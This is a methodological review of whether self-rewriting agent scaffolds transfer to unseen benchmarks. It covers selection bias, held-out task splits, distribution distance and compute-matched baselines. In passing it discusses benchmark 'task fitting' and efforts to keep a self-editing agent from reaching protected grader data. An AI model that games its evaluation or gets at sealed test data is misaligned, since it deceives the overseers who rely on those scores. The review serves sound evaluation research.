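# Do self-improving agent scaffolds transfer to unseen benchmarks? Tests and statistical evidence

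## Scaffolds that rewrite themselves, and what a claim of transfer says

A self-improving agent scaffold is a program that lets a language model act on a computer and that an automated search repeatedly rewrites. The model itself stays fixed. In each round, a language model reads the results of earlier attempts and edits the scaffold's code or prompts, and the search keeps the versions that score best on a set of tasks. Since 2025, research groups have reported large gains from this procedure, many of them on programming benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a set way of grading the answers). It is harder to establish whether the gains carry over to benchmarks that weren't used in the search, because agents succeed and fail partly by chance, and repeated search on the same tasks can fit the scaffold to those tasks alone.

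### What a scaffold is

A language model takes in text and returns text; on its own it cannot open a file or run a test. If the task is to fix a bug in a Python library, the scaffold sends the model the bug report, instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a request to open a file, the scaffold opens it and puts the contents into the next message, and this continues until the model submits a fix. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts everything around the model's weights as part of the scaffold: prompts, the control flow that determines when the agent plans, acts or stops, tool interfaces, memory, and the rules for what the model sees at each step. These choices affect whether the same model reads the right file before editing it, or recovers after a command fails.

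Many papers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses "harness" and treats the two words as near synonyms. It distinguishes between improving an agent by training the model further and improving it by changing the scaffold, which is typically faster and easier to undo.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite a small program that improves other programs. They said this was "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model itself never changed. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used a separate "meta agent" that wrote new agents in code, drawing on an archive of those it had already created.

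### One search, step by step

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system in which the agent that solves the tasks also edits its own code, so there is no separate meta agent. The seed scaffold, the version from which the search starts, could open files, run shell commands and call sub-agents, but it could change a file only by overwriting all of it.

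A round begins with the current scaffold attempting every task in the benchmark set, while the system stores its scores, costs and times. The best version so far then looks through the archive of past versions and their results, picks one improvement, and writes it into the code. The new version attempts all the same tasks. If it sets a new record, it becomes both the base for the next edit and the agent that writes that edit. Otherwise, it stays in the archive as an example of a change that didn't help, and the search returns to the earlier best version. After the planned number of rounds, the code is frozen. A search run is one complete execution of this procedure, from seed to selected version, and the evolved scaffold is the selected and frozen version. SICA's main search run had fifteen rounds and cost about $7,000 in model fees.

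Other systems change parts of this design. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, branches from many archived versions, whereas SICA always continues from the best one. Xia and colleagues nevertheless describe most such methods as one loop that runs the current scaffold, turns the records into feedback, generates candidates from that feedback, and keeps the highest scorer among the candidates and the current scaffold.

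SICA defines "best" by a utility in which the benchmark score counts for half, low cost for a quarter and speed for a quarter. Cutting the cost per problem from $5 to $1 therefore adds 0.1 to the utility, as much as raising the score by 20 percentage points (arithmetic from the published formula).

The benchmark set included 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from popular Python projects. The grader checks each fix by running the project's tests. The set also included 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, as well as one exercise in editing files and one in finding where a piece of code defines a given name. On the SWE-bench tasks, the seed scored 17% and the fourteenth rewrite scored highest at 53%, the figure Robeyns and colleagues report in their abstract. Progress was uneven. Version 12 scored 44%, version 13 scored 27%, and version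 15, the last, scored 51%. The LiveCodeBench score rose much less, from 65% to 71%.

The 36-point gain may partly reflect a low starting score. The system cancelled any attempt after five minutes, and Robeyns and colleagues concede that this may have held the seed agent below what its model could otherwise do. They add that much of the early improvement came from features that made editing faster and cheaper. A faster editing tool is a real improvement, but how many more tasks it helps solve depends on how tight the time limit is.

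The other part concerns the tasks, which a study can use in three ways. Feedback from the search set guides the rewriting, scores on the gate set determine which versions are kept, and the sealed set is used only for the final measurement. SICA used the same tasks for all three purposes, so it had no sealed set, and the best of sixteen noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winning version is. The result is good evidence that the search found something useful for these 50 tasks under this time limit, but it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

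### The quantity at stake

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold working together. To isolate the scaffold, one holds the model constant and takes a difference. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the seed scaffold solves task x in a single attempt, and p₁(x) the same probability for the evolved scaffold. The gain on a distribution of tasks D is then

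Δ(D) = the mean, over tasks x drawn from D, of p₁(x) − p₀(x).

If the seed solves a task 30% of the time and the evolved scaffold solves it 50% of the time, the task contributes 0.2. When a grader gives partial credit, the expected score replaces the probability.

D stands for the kind of work that the claim is about, and a benchmark is a finite sample of it. Zelikman and colleagues distinguish the goal, which is expected utility over a whole distribution of tasks, from what the search can raise, which is only the average over the tasks it has. The source benchmark is the one the search ran on, and a target benchmark is an unseen one used for testing. The evolved scaffold's score minus the seed's score is called the source gain on the source benchmark and the transfer gain on a target benchmark. The transfer ratio is the transfer gain divided by the source gain. Since Δ is a mean, it can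 be positive even when the evolved scaffold fails tasks that the seed solved. Each such task is a regression, and a task that the seed failed and the evolved scaffold solves is a rescue.

Nobody observes p₀ and p₁ directly. What an experimenter sees are runs, each of them one attempt by an agent at one task; a run on every task of a set makes up a pass. Three summaries of such runs are common. The success rate of a single attempt is pass@1. Avg@k is the mean success rate over k attempts per task, and it estimates the same thing as pass@1 with less noise. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. An invented case with three tasks and four runs on each shows how far they can part:

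| | Seed: successes in 4 runs | Evolved: successes in 4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 | 2 |
| Task B | 2 | 2 |
| Task C | 0 | 2 |
| Avg@4 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@4 | 67% | 100% |

The evolved scaffold scores much higher than the seed on Pass@4 but no higher on Avg@4, which corresponds to Δ. It has become less reliable on one task and now occasionally succeeds on another. A single pass of the seed would score either 33% or 67%, depending on whether it solved task B. For users who need consistent success, Anthropic describes a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the probability that three attempts all succeed is about 42%, while the probability that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

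### Five claims that share a vocabulary

Even with the measure settled, "the improvement generalizes" can mean several things, because D can be almost anything. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, observe that when a study stops all updates before testing, the kind of transfer it examines depends on how the search tasks relate to the test tasks. At least five versions of the claim are in use.

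- The evolved scaffold is better on the search tasks. SICA's 53% belongs here. So does the rise of 7.7 points, to 83.2%, that Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, report on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of 89 tasks in a command shell on which they both searched and measured.
- It is better on unseen tasks of the same benchmark. On another terminal benchmark, TerminalWorld, Zhang and colleagues gave the search 94 tasks and kept 41 others for the test, where the frozen scaffold gained 7.3 points over its seed.
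- It is better on another benchmark of the same kind. Xia and colleagues evolved a scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it gained 6.0 points, and ran it unchanged on SWE-bench Verified, where it gained 1.8. Both benchmarks consist of programming and system work, with different tasks and formats.
- It is better in a new domain. Hu and colleagues took agents that their search had found on mathematics problems and tried them on reading comprehension, among other things, and reported that they still did well.
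- It is better with another model. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports such a test on SWE-bench Verified, with no further search or code changes. Two scaffolds found with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.3% and 85.0% when DeepSeek V4 Flash ran them, against 81.7% for the initial scaffold; two found with DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 79.2% and 76.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna, against 75.0%.

Changing the model tests something different from the other four changes. A scaffold full of hints about particular tasks would help almost any model on those tasks, so success with a second model is weak evidence of transfer to new tasks unless the tasks are new as well. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) sensibly reports transfer across benchmarks and transfer across models as separate results. Transfer across models isn't guaranteed either, since parts of a scaffold that help a weaker model may hinder a stronger one. Robeyns and colleagues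 tested SICA on AIME and GPQA Diamond, two sets of hard mathematics and science questions. The model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, while the whole agent, which used o3-mini for its reasoning, averaged 76% over the two. They suspect that crude reasoning aids in the scaffold interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

Of the four claims about tasks, a broader one can be true of a scaffold even when a narrower one is false. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks this most directly, using generated games at five levels of transfer. The levels are the same game instances, unseen instances of equal difficulty, harder unseen instances, other games that draw on the same main capability (exploring, planning or reasoning), and games that draw on a different one. The paper tests three self-improvement methods on six games, for 18 pairs of method and game. Scores rose on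 unseen instances of equal difficulty in 16 of the 18 pairs but fell on instances the agent had already met in 8, so a scaffold can get better at new instances while getting worse at old ones.

Transfer also depended on direction. After refinement on the game Hero, all three methods did better on the game Sweepmine, closing 11% to 20% of the gap between the initial agent and a reference score. After refinement on Sweepmine, all three did slightly worse on Hero. Those losses were only 2% or 3% of the gap and may well be noise, but the contrast between the two directions is harder to dismiss. Games with fixed rules are convenient for testing but very different from software engineering, and two of the six games had only five test tasks each. Still, the results show that success at one level does not justify a claim about the next.

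The line between another benchmark of the same kind and a new domain is partly a matter of judgment. So is the use of the term out-of-distribution (OOD), which means drawn from a different kind of task than those in the search. Xia and colleagues call SWE-bench Verified OOD for a search on terminal tasks, whereas Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, call three external benchmarks in-distribution because the search had used other tasks from the same families. Both usages are defensible, but the two papers' labels can't be compared directly. Mixing benchmarks in the search blurs the line further. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a search that draws every batch of tasks from five benchmarks in different domains, and tests the result both on unseen tasks from those benchmarks and on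 five benchmarks that its first stage never used. A study therefore needs to specify which of the tasks, tools, grader and subject matter changed between search and test.

### The scaffold, the method and the cause

Papers also switch between claiming that a scaffold transfers and claiming that a method produces scaffolds that transfer. The first claim is about one frozen program, and testing that program on enough target tasks can settle it. The second is about all the scaffolds the method would produce over repeated runs, so it depends on the average of Δ over search runs. A single search run gives one observation for estimating that average, however many tasks the experimenter tests the scaffold on.

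STOP is an early example of the difference. Zelikman and colleagues ran their search five times on one problem, a puzzle about recovering a hidden rule from noisy data, and reported the mean. For the transfer test, they selected one of the better-performing programs and tried it on five new problems. It beat the seed on all five, by margins from 1.5 points to almost 54. This is decent evidence about the program they chose, but much weaker evidence about what a typical run of STOP would produce, because they had picked a good one. There is also reason to expect search runs to differ. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that early ideas heavily influenced later ones, and that a poor first suggestion often lowered the quality of those that followed.

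A claim that a scaffold transfers because of X is stronger still. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that what evolves is "general agent competence" rather than patches for one benchmark. This is one explanation of their scores, but others can fit the same scores, such as the scaffold using more computation on each task. They acknowledge that their comparison of the evolved scaffold with its seed does not isolate the effect of individual skills.

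SICA shows why the cause of a gain matters. Its ninth version added a tool that finds definitions by parsing Python code, and its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% in that one step. Robeyns and colleagues remark that the tool perhaps exploited the fact that their benchmarks were mostly in Python. If the tool caused the jump, we should expect a similar gain on other Python projects and little or none on Java projects. If a more general change caused it, the gain should appear in both. The SWE-bench score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and its fall back to 27% four versions later is a reason not to explain any single step with much confidence.

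Recursive self-improvement is appealing, as Zhou and colleagues put it, because an improvement may make a system better at producing further improvements. Robeyns and colleagues hoped for this compounding in SICA, where the improved agent writes the next edit. But rewriting a scaffold is a different task from fixing a bug in somebody else's library, so the hope presupposes that gains transfer from the benchmark to self-modification. A scaffold that has only been fitted to its search tasks has gained nothing that helps it rewrite itself. Xu and colleagues accordingly reserve "self-improvement" for gains that persist on tasks the search never used, and call the remainder "task fitting". Gains on outside benchmarks make compounding more plausible but do not establish it because, as Zelikman and colleagues caution, a program that is better at improving other programs need not be better at improving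 itself. Testing for compounding requires a further experiment, in which the evolved scaffold and the seed each act as the rewriter and the experimenter compares the scaffolds they produce.

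## Keeping the test tasks out of the search

Any test of transfer needs tasks that had no influence on the scaffold. Hiding the test tasks from the model that rewrites the code is necessary but not enough, because the search also uses scores to choose between versions, which can fit the scaffold to tasks the model never read.

### Search, gate and sealed tasks

*RSIHub* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that runs several self-improvement methods on the same infrastructure and gives each task one of the three roles. One of its benchmarks, τ³ Banking, has 97 customer-service tasks that require looking up information in a knowledge base. The search set has 50 tasks, the gate set has 20 and the sealed set has 27. A new version's score on the gate tasks determines whether later edits may build on it.

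Sealing off the test tasks takes some engineering, because the agent that edits the scaffold can run commands and open files. RSIHub keeps the grader, the protected task data and the record of scores outside the part of the system that the agent may change. Wang and colleagues tried 60 times to get protected data to the agent during an edit and failed each time, though they limit their conclusion to the kinds of attack they tried.

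At the start of a search, the gate tasks are as unfamiliar as the sealed ones. If the experimenter scored only one candidate on them, the score would be an unbiased estimate of its performance on similar tasks. But when the experimenter selects the highest scorer among several candidates, its gate score tends to be too high, as with SICA's best of sixteen. Later edits start from that winner, so luck in one round also affects the candidates in the next.

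A gate set of validation tasks is still useful because it can stop the search from accepting edits that help only on the search tasks. *VERSE* (2026) uses this set sparingly. In each round, it archives only the candidate that does best on the search tasks, and it then uses the validation tasks to choose among the archived versions. If every validation estimate is within *a* of the true value, the chosen version is at most 2*a* worse than the best one in the archive. However, the chosen version's validation score still overstates its quality.

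### The best of twenty equal candidates

Suppose that K candidates all have the same true success rate μ. Candidate k scores μ + σZₖ on the gate set, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error and the Zₖ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The probability that all K draws fall below z is Φ(z)^K, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, whose mean is

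κ(K) = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz,

with φ the normal density. Numerically, κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The best of 20 equally good candidates therefore scores, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the truth.

Repeated runs of an unchanged agent give a value for σ. When Wang and colleagues ran the same seed twice under identical conditions, the two passes disagreed on 12.0% to 18.9% of tasks, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The highest rate was for the MiniSWE agent on τ³ Banking. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single run. Disagreement on 18.9% of tasks implies an average variance of 0.0945 per task, so the score of one pass over n tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.0945/n). This is about 3 points for all 97 tasks and 7 points for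 the 20 gate tasks.

A search that tries 20 versions, all exactly as good as the seed, will on average show a gain of about 13 points (7 × 1.87), or two to three extra gate tasks out of 20. The seed's own score is noisy too, but nobody picked it for being high, so its error averages out to zero. With the ten gate tasks in a 45/10/34 split of Terminal-Bench 2.1, noise alone would produce a gain of about 18 points. Running every candidate four times on each gate task would halve these gains.

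The example assumes equal candidates with independent errors, which makes it simple and somewhat extreme. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, allow the candidates' true success rates to differ, with a standard deviation of s. The winner's expected overstatement is then

κ(K) · σ² / √(s² + σ²).

If s equals σ, the overstatement in the example falls from 13 points to 9, and the winner's true score is 9 points above the average candidate's. But the average candidate may be worse than the seed. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where language models rewrote their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the previous version.

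Run-to-run noise is independent across candidates as long as each gets its own runs. Luck in the choice of tasks is less independent, because versions that share most of their code tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Shared luck moves all candidates together, so it does not affect which one wins. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured how far a formula can overshoot in a neighbouring field, automated search for machine-learning models. With up to 80 candidates, choosing the winner on the test set inflated the winner's accuracy by an average of 0.27 points, against a theoretical bound of 1.30. A small part of the gap arises because the bound uses √(2 ln K), which is 2.96 for 80 candidates, while the exact κ is about 2.43.

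A study can also use its own records to estimate how much the best of several useless candidates would appear to gain by chance. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) did this for a search over prompts with 100 validation tasks. On a question-answering benchmark, the best of nine useless candidates would typically gain 2.6 points, and would gain more than 4.6 in one case out of twenty. The search gained only 1.3 points, less than chance alone usually produces. On a mathematics benchmark, the search gained 6.0 points, above the 4.9 that chance would exceed in one case out of twenty, and the winning prompt also gained about 4.4 points on held-out test tasks.

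### Fresh runs and fresh tasks

The gate score of candidate k can be written as μₖ + aₖ + eₖ, where μₖ is its success rate over the whole distribution of tasks, aₖ is how much better these gate tasks suit it than tasks in general, and eₖ is the luck of these particular runs. The last two terms are measurement error, and selection favours candidates with high values of both. Rerunning the frozen winner on the same tasks removes the noise bias, because the new eₖ is zero on average. But aₖ stays the same, and removing it requires different tasks.

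*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) singles out three rounds in which the accepted versions scored lower on fresh runs. They scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search chose them, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on the fresh runs, an average drop of 3 points. A lucky score can also stall a search. In another search run, eight candidates in a row were rejected for scoring below one outlier, although they were all within noise of it. The paper's remedy is to measure each accepted version again before comparing the next candidate with it.

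Hu and Tang's main experiment mostly concerns the other part of the error, fit to the particular items. Their loops scored rewritten instructions on a fixed set of short classification and mathematics questions, reused in every round. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Short questions produce little of the run-to-run noise seen with agents working in a shell, so most of this gap probably reflects fit to the items. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 items showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

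Even a small set of items kept out of selection helps. Hu and Tang scored the seed scaffold and the current version on 64 such items, using a tenth of the resources that the loop's own evaluations needed. This removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, roughly the size of a typical gain.

Cawley and Talbot described this kind of selection bias in machine learning in 2010, and in 2015 Dwork and colleagues, as well as Blum and Hardt, derived limits on how much reusing one held-out set can cause overfitting. Reuse is riskier than a single comparison because each result influences the next candidate. A search that makes ten yes-or-no gate decisions follows one path through a tree of about 1,000 possible candidates. In the worst case, its bias on a fixed set of tasks approaches that of picking the best of 1,000, about 3.2σ, compared with 1.54σ for the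 best of ten candidates fixed in advance. Hu and Tang's loops did better than this worst case. The gains measured at later acceptances were inflated by less than a model with fresh items implied, possibly because an incumbent that scored well by luck is hard to beat.

Researchers can make a sealed set less reliable in the same way. If they look at sealed results, change their method and measure again, the sealed tasks become gate tasks.

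### Gains inside and outside the search

Wang and colleagues tested four methods with GPT-5.4 as the model. GEPA edits mainly prompts, A-Evolve edits prompts and skills, AHE can edit the whole scaffold, and Hyperagents can also edit parts of the search procedure. With MiniSWE as the seed on τ³ Banking, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| | Search (50) | Gate (20) | Sealed (27) | All (97) |
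|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 12 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| GEPA | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 17 | 8 | 7 | 32 |
| AHE | 16 | 7 | 5 | 28 |
| A-Evolve | 12 | 6 | 9 | 27 |

Hyperagents had the best overall score but solved two fewer sealed tasks than the seed. GEPA nearly doubled the seed's score on the gate tasks but also solved two fewer sealed tasks. Selection bias produces this pattern, but noise alone could explain the sealed losses. At the disagreement rate above, the difference in tasks solved between two passes of the same scaffold over 27 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so only AHE's loss of four is somewhat unusual.

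The sealed results were better in other comparisons. On Terminal Bench 2, all four methods raised MiniSWE from 10 of the 20 sealed tasks to 14 or 15. On τ³ Banking, they raised another seed, the coding agent Codex, from 3 of the 27 sealed tasks to between 6 and 8. But each set of four gains shares a single pass of the seed as its baseline, so one unlucky pass would inflate all four, even on sealed tasks. This may well have happened with Codex. It scored 24.7% overall in this comparison, but in repeated passes the unchanged agent averaged 29.6% outside the framework and 33.0% inside it. The evolved versions scored between 28.9% and 34.0%.

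Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESS COMPASS*, used a much larger held-out set. They ran their search on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 450, starting from a scaffold whose only tool was a shell. Their method, HarnessCompass, raised the score from 54% to 66% on the 50 search tasks and from 51.6% to 60.4% on the 450 held-out tasks. AHE, starting from the same scaffold, went from 54% to 63% and from 51.6% to 54.7%. About three quarters of HarnessCompass's gain carried over to the held-out tasks, compared with only a third of AHE's. HarnessCompass's lead over AHE was 3 points on the search tasks, or one or two tasks, and 5.7 points on the held-out tasks, or about 26 tasks.

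HarnessCompass has no separate gate set and accepts an edit when the score on the 50 search tasks rises. It relies instead on a rule about what an edit may contain. The editing model must discard anything that names a task, a test or a private function in the code under repair, and must give each piece of advice a general condition for when it applies. Adding the parts of the method one at a time had these effects:

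| | Search tasks (50) | Held-out tasks (450) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With the rule on content | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Plus the agent's own reports of what hindered it | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Plus separate edits to code and guidance, then merged | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The agent's reports raised the search score by 4 points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6. Judged by the search score alone, the reports would have looked like progress and the final addition would have shown no benefit. If the held-out results in the same table influenced which version became HarnessCompass, the 450 held-out tasks helped to choose the method, and its 60.4% is slightly inflated.

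*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a method built around checking rewrites on a validation split that shares no tasks with the search set. RSEA rewrites a text of strategy, skills and procedures that comes before each task in the prompt. A new text replaces the working version if it does at least as well on the validation split. It becomes the version for final testing only if it strictly beats the best validation score so far. If no text beats the empty one, the search returns the base agent unchanged.

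The gate's benefit depended on the benchmark. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search without the validation split, selecting on the search tasks instead. The resulting agent scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test tasks, compared with 67.3% with the gate and 63.6% for the base agent. The gate made little difference to the test score, but without a test set the ungated version would have looked perfect. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, every rewritten text scored lower on validation than using no text, so RSEA kept the base agent. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a rival method without a gate, scored 0.136 there, compared with 0.429 for the base agent. This is only suggestive evidence for the gate, because Dynamic Cheatsheet also differs from RSEA in other ways.

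Nguyen and colleagues call their procedure "monotone-safe". This holds by construction for the validation score, but they concede that it may not hold on every test sample when the validation set is small. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer, the validation score rose from 20% to 36%. On the 60 test tasks, RSEA solved one fewer than the base agent (40.0% versus 41.7%).

### How far away the target is

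Held-out tasks from the source benchmark can still be very similar to the search tasks, even though their answers differ. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, point out that SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 repositories, and that 46% of its tasks come from one of them, the web framework Django. A random sample of 50 tasks will contain about 23 from Django. An edit that suits Django's way of running tests can help on nearly half of the held-out tasks, even if it mentions no specific task.

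In the HarnessCompass results, Django accounts for about 25 of the 46 additional tasks solved, only slightly more than its share of the benchmark. Django-specific edits therefore cannot explain the whole gain. Scores on two other repositories, Sphinx and pytest, rose by even more points, but a random sample would usually include tasks from both. A cleaner design puts each repository entirely on one side of the split. Shibaev and colleagues had to divide a single repository's code in their experiments, so they kept all classes that inherit from one another on the same side.

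Those experiments suggest that sharing a repository does not guarantee transfer when the task format changes. Shibaev and colleagues took models that other groups had trained on records of agents fixing bugs, mostly to raise SWE-bench scores. They tested them on three other kinds of Django task: writing a method from its description, completing a half-written method, and repairing a broken one. The training brought little or no gain on these tasks. The training had changed the models' weights rather than a scaffold, and the tests ran without an agent, so they could not have detected better use of tools. Still, the result is consistent with the models having become better at one format and workflow.

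How a benchmark is graded and who wrote it matter for similar reasons. A scaffold that always runs the existing tests before submitting has an advantage where hidden tests decide the grade, but perhaps none where a person reviews the code. Two benchmarks by the same authors may have similar instructions, time limits and definitions of a finished task, so success on both is weaker evidence of transfer than success on two unrelated benchmarks.

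Contamination is a separate problem, in which the underlying model saw the benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. It affects both the seed and the evolved scaffold, because they use the same model. Suppose the seed solves 40% of clean tasks and the evolved scaffold 50%, and the model has memorized 30% of the benchmark well enough to solve those tasks with either scaffold. The scores become 58% and 65%, and a gain of 10 points shrinks to 7. Contamination can also inflate the gain, if the evolved scaffold prompts the model to recall solutions that it doesn't recall with the seed. The model that writes the edits may also remember the target benchmark, and that knowledge can shape its edits even if the search gets no feedback from the benchmark's tasks.

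Some of these distances can be put into numbers. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, labelled each of their 100 search tasks and each task in two target benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. They then calculated the total variation distance between the proportions of each label,

D = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|,

where p(z) and q(z) are the shares of category z among the search tasks and the target tasks, and the sum runs over all categories. The distance is 0 for identical proportions and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. For application domains, the search set compares with DeepSWE as follows:

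| Domain | Search tasks | DeepSWE | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product workflows | 59.0% | 2.7% | 56.3 |
| Programming and development | 11.0% | 67.3% | 56.3 |
| Systems and services | 15.0% | 10.6% | 4.4 |
| Data and content processing | 3.0% | 13.3% | 10.3 |
| Scientific and machine-learning computing | 1.0% | 4.4% | 3.4 |
| Security and cryptography | 11.0% | 1.8% | 9.2 |

The differences sum to 139.9 percentage points, and halving that gives a distance of 0.70. About 70 of the 100 search tasks would have to change category for the proportions to match.

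The distance needs a baseline, because two random samples from the same benchmark also differ. Xia and colleagues split DeepSWE at random 10,000 times and found an average distance of 0.13 between the parts. For Terminal-Bench, the average was 0.18, while the distance between its test portion and their search set was 0.64. A language model assigned the labels, and a second pass over 12 tasks from each set matched its labels on 10 to 12 tasks per set. If every doubtful label were changed to bring the sets closer, DeepSWE's distance would still be 0.64.

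The choice of categories matters far more than labelling errors. If product workflows and programming were combined into one software development category, that category would contain 70% of the tasks on both sides, and the distance would drop from 0.70 to 0.14 (this report's calculation from the table). Total variation also does not account for how similar two categories are, so a move from product workflows to programming counts as much as a move to cryptography.

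Calling a benchmark "out-of-distribution" means little unless the study names the dimension, because which of two benchmarks is further from the search set can change with the dimension. By application domain, DeepSWE is further away than Terminal-Bench, with a distance of 0.70 against 0.61. By type of task, such as repairing software, building something new or configuring a system, Terminal-Bench is much further away, at 0.92 against 0.47. DeepSWE's distance is only 0.37 by programming language, yet none of its 91 repositories is among the 11 in the search set.

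Proportions also do not show whether any individual task is new, because a target benchmark can have a very different mix from the search set and still contain only familiar kinds of task. Xia and colleagues therefore add a stricter criterion based on eight kinds of requirement, such as compatibility with existing behaviour or limits on performance. They call a target task compositionally out-of-distribution if its exact combination of requirements never occurs in the search set. By this criterion, 49 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 are new, but only 16 of the 113 in DeepSWE.

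## Equal budgets and fair baselines

A gain on sealed tasks shows that an evolved scaffold beats its seed, but not that the search was a good use of computation. A search runs the agent hundreds of times, and the version it selects may also use more computation on every new task than the seed does. That computation could have gone toward several attempts per task, more reasoning in each attempt, or a larger model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) splits an observed gain into overfitting, test-time scaling (extra computation used while solving each task) and a remainder that sets an upper bound on generalizable improvement. In many settings, overfitting or test-time scaling explained a large share of the gain. Sealed tasks can reveal overfitting but not test-time scaling, because a scaffold that calls the model three times as often will usually do better on them too.

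The simplest baseline is a majority vote, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared it with searched scaffolds on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using GPT-4.1 nano. They tested two published search methods and a deliberately crude one, which asked a model for 50 independent scaffolds and kept the highest scorer. All three methods chose their scaffolds on the 2024 problems and did worse than a majority vote on the 2025 problems. The crude search was about as good as ShinkaEvolve, one of the published methods. When the researchers re-evaluated the crude search's most promising candidates more thoroughly before choosing, they found a scaffold that roughly matched a majority vote over ten answers.

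The vote and the random search test different claims. A scaffold that loses to the vote isn't worth using, while a tie with random search means that the search method adds nothing to repeated guessing. Voting works for short answers that can be compared, but it is poorly suited to bug fixes because two correct fixes for the same bug are rarely identical.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison for agents that work in a command shell. The researchers gave four methods the same seed scaffold, whose only tool was a shell, and a budget of five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

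- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each starting from a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution runs AHE, which rewrites one scaffold for all tasks. Each of five versions, including the seed, attempts every task once.
- Harness scaling rewrites the scaffold separately for each task, after each attempt at it.

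Both experiments ran AHE with the part that fetches benchmark-tuned scaffolds from outside sources switched off. In one experiment, the methods had no access to the tasks' unit tests and relied on the model's own judgment. In the other, they used the tests for feedback and to pick the final answer. The table gives success rates averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs of each experiment.

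| | No tests: pass@1 | With tests: pass@1 | With tests: pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

With tests available, parallel sampling's 12-point lead over harness evolution on pass@1 overstates the difference. Parallel sampling uses the tests to select a successful attempt whenever any of the five succeeds, so its reported pass@1 is actually its pass@5, and the two columns match. Harness evolution's pass@5 is 79.0%, only 3 points lower.

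Wang and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that most of harness evolution's benefit came from having several attempts. In a single attempt, the evolved scaffold beat the seed by only 2.1 points. That is within the noise, since the unchanged seed's own score with GPT-5.4 mini differed by 2.5 points between the two experiments (59.4% and 56.9%). They also doubled the budget to ten attempts, though only with Claude Opus 4.6. This raised parallel sampling's score with tests from 84.8% to 88.7%, but harness evolution's single-attempt score only from 73.0% to 73.6%.

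Defenders of scaffold search can reply that parallel sampling needs tests at the time of use to choose among its attempts, while a frozen scaffold does not. A developer with a new bug has no hidden tests for choosing among five patches. Where a reliable checker exists, as with formal proofs, it is fair to compare scaffolds with parallel sampling that uses the checker to choose. Elsewhere, the fair comparison is with parallel sampling in which the model chooses among its own attempts, which scored 72.3%, 4.1 points above the seed.

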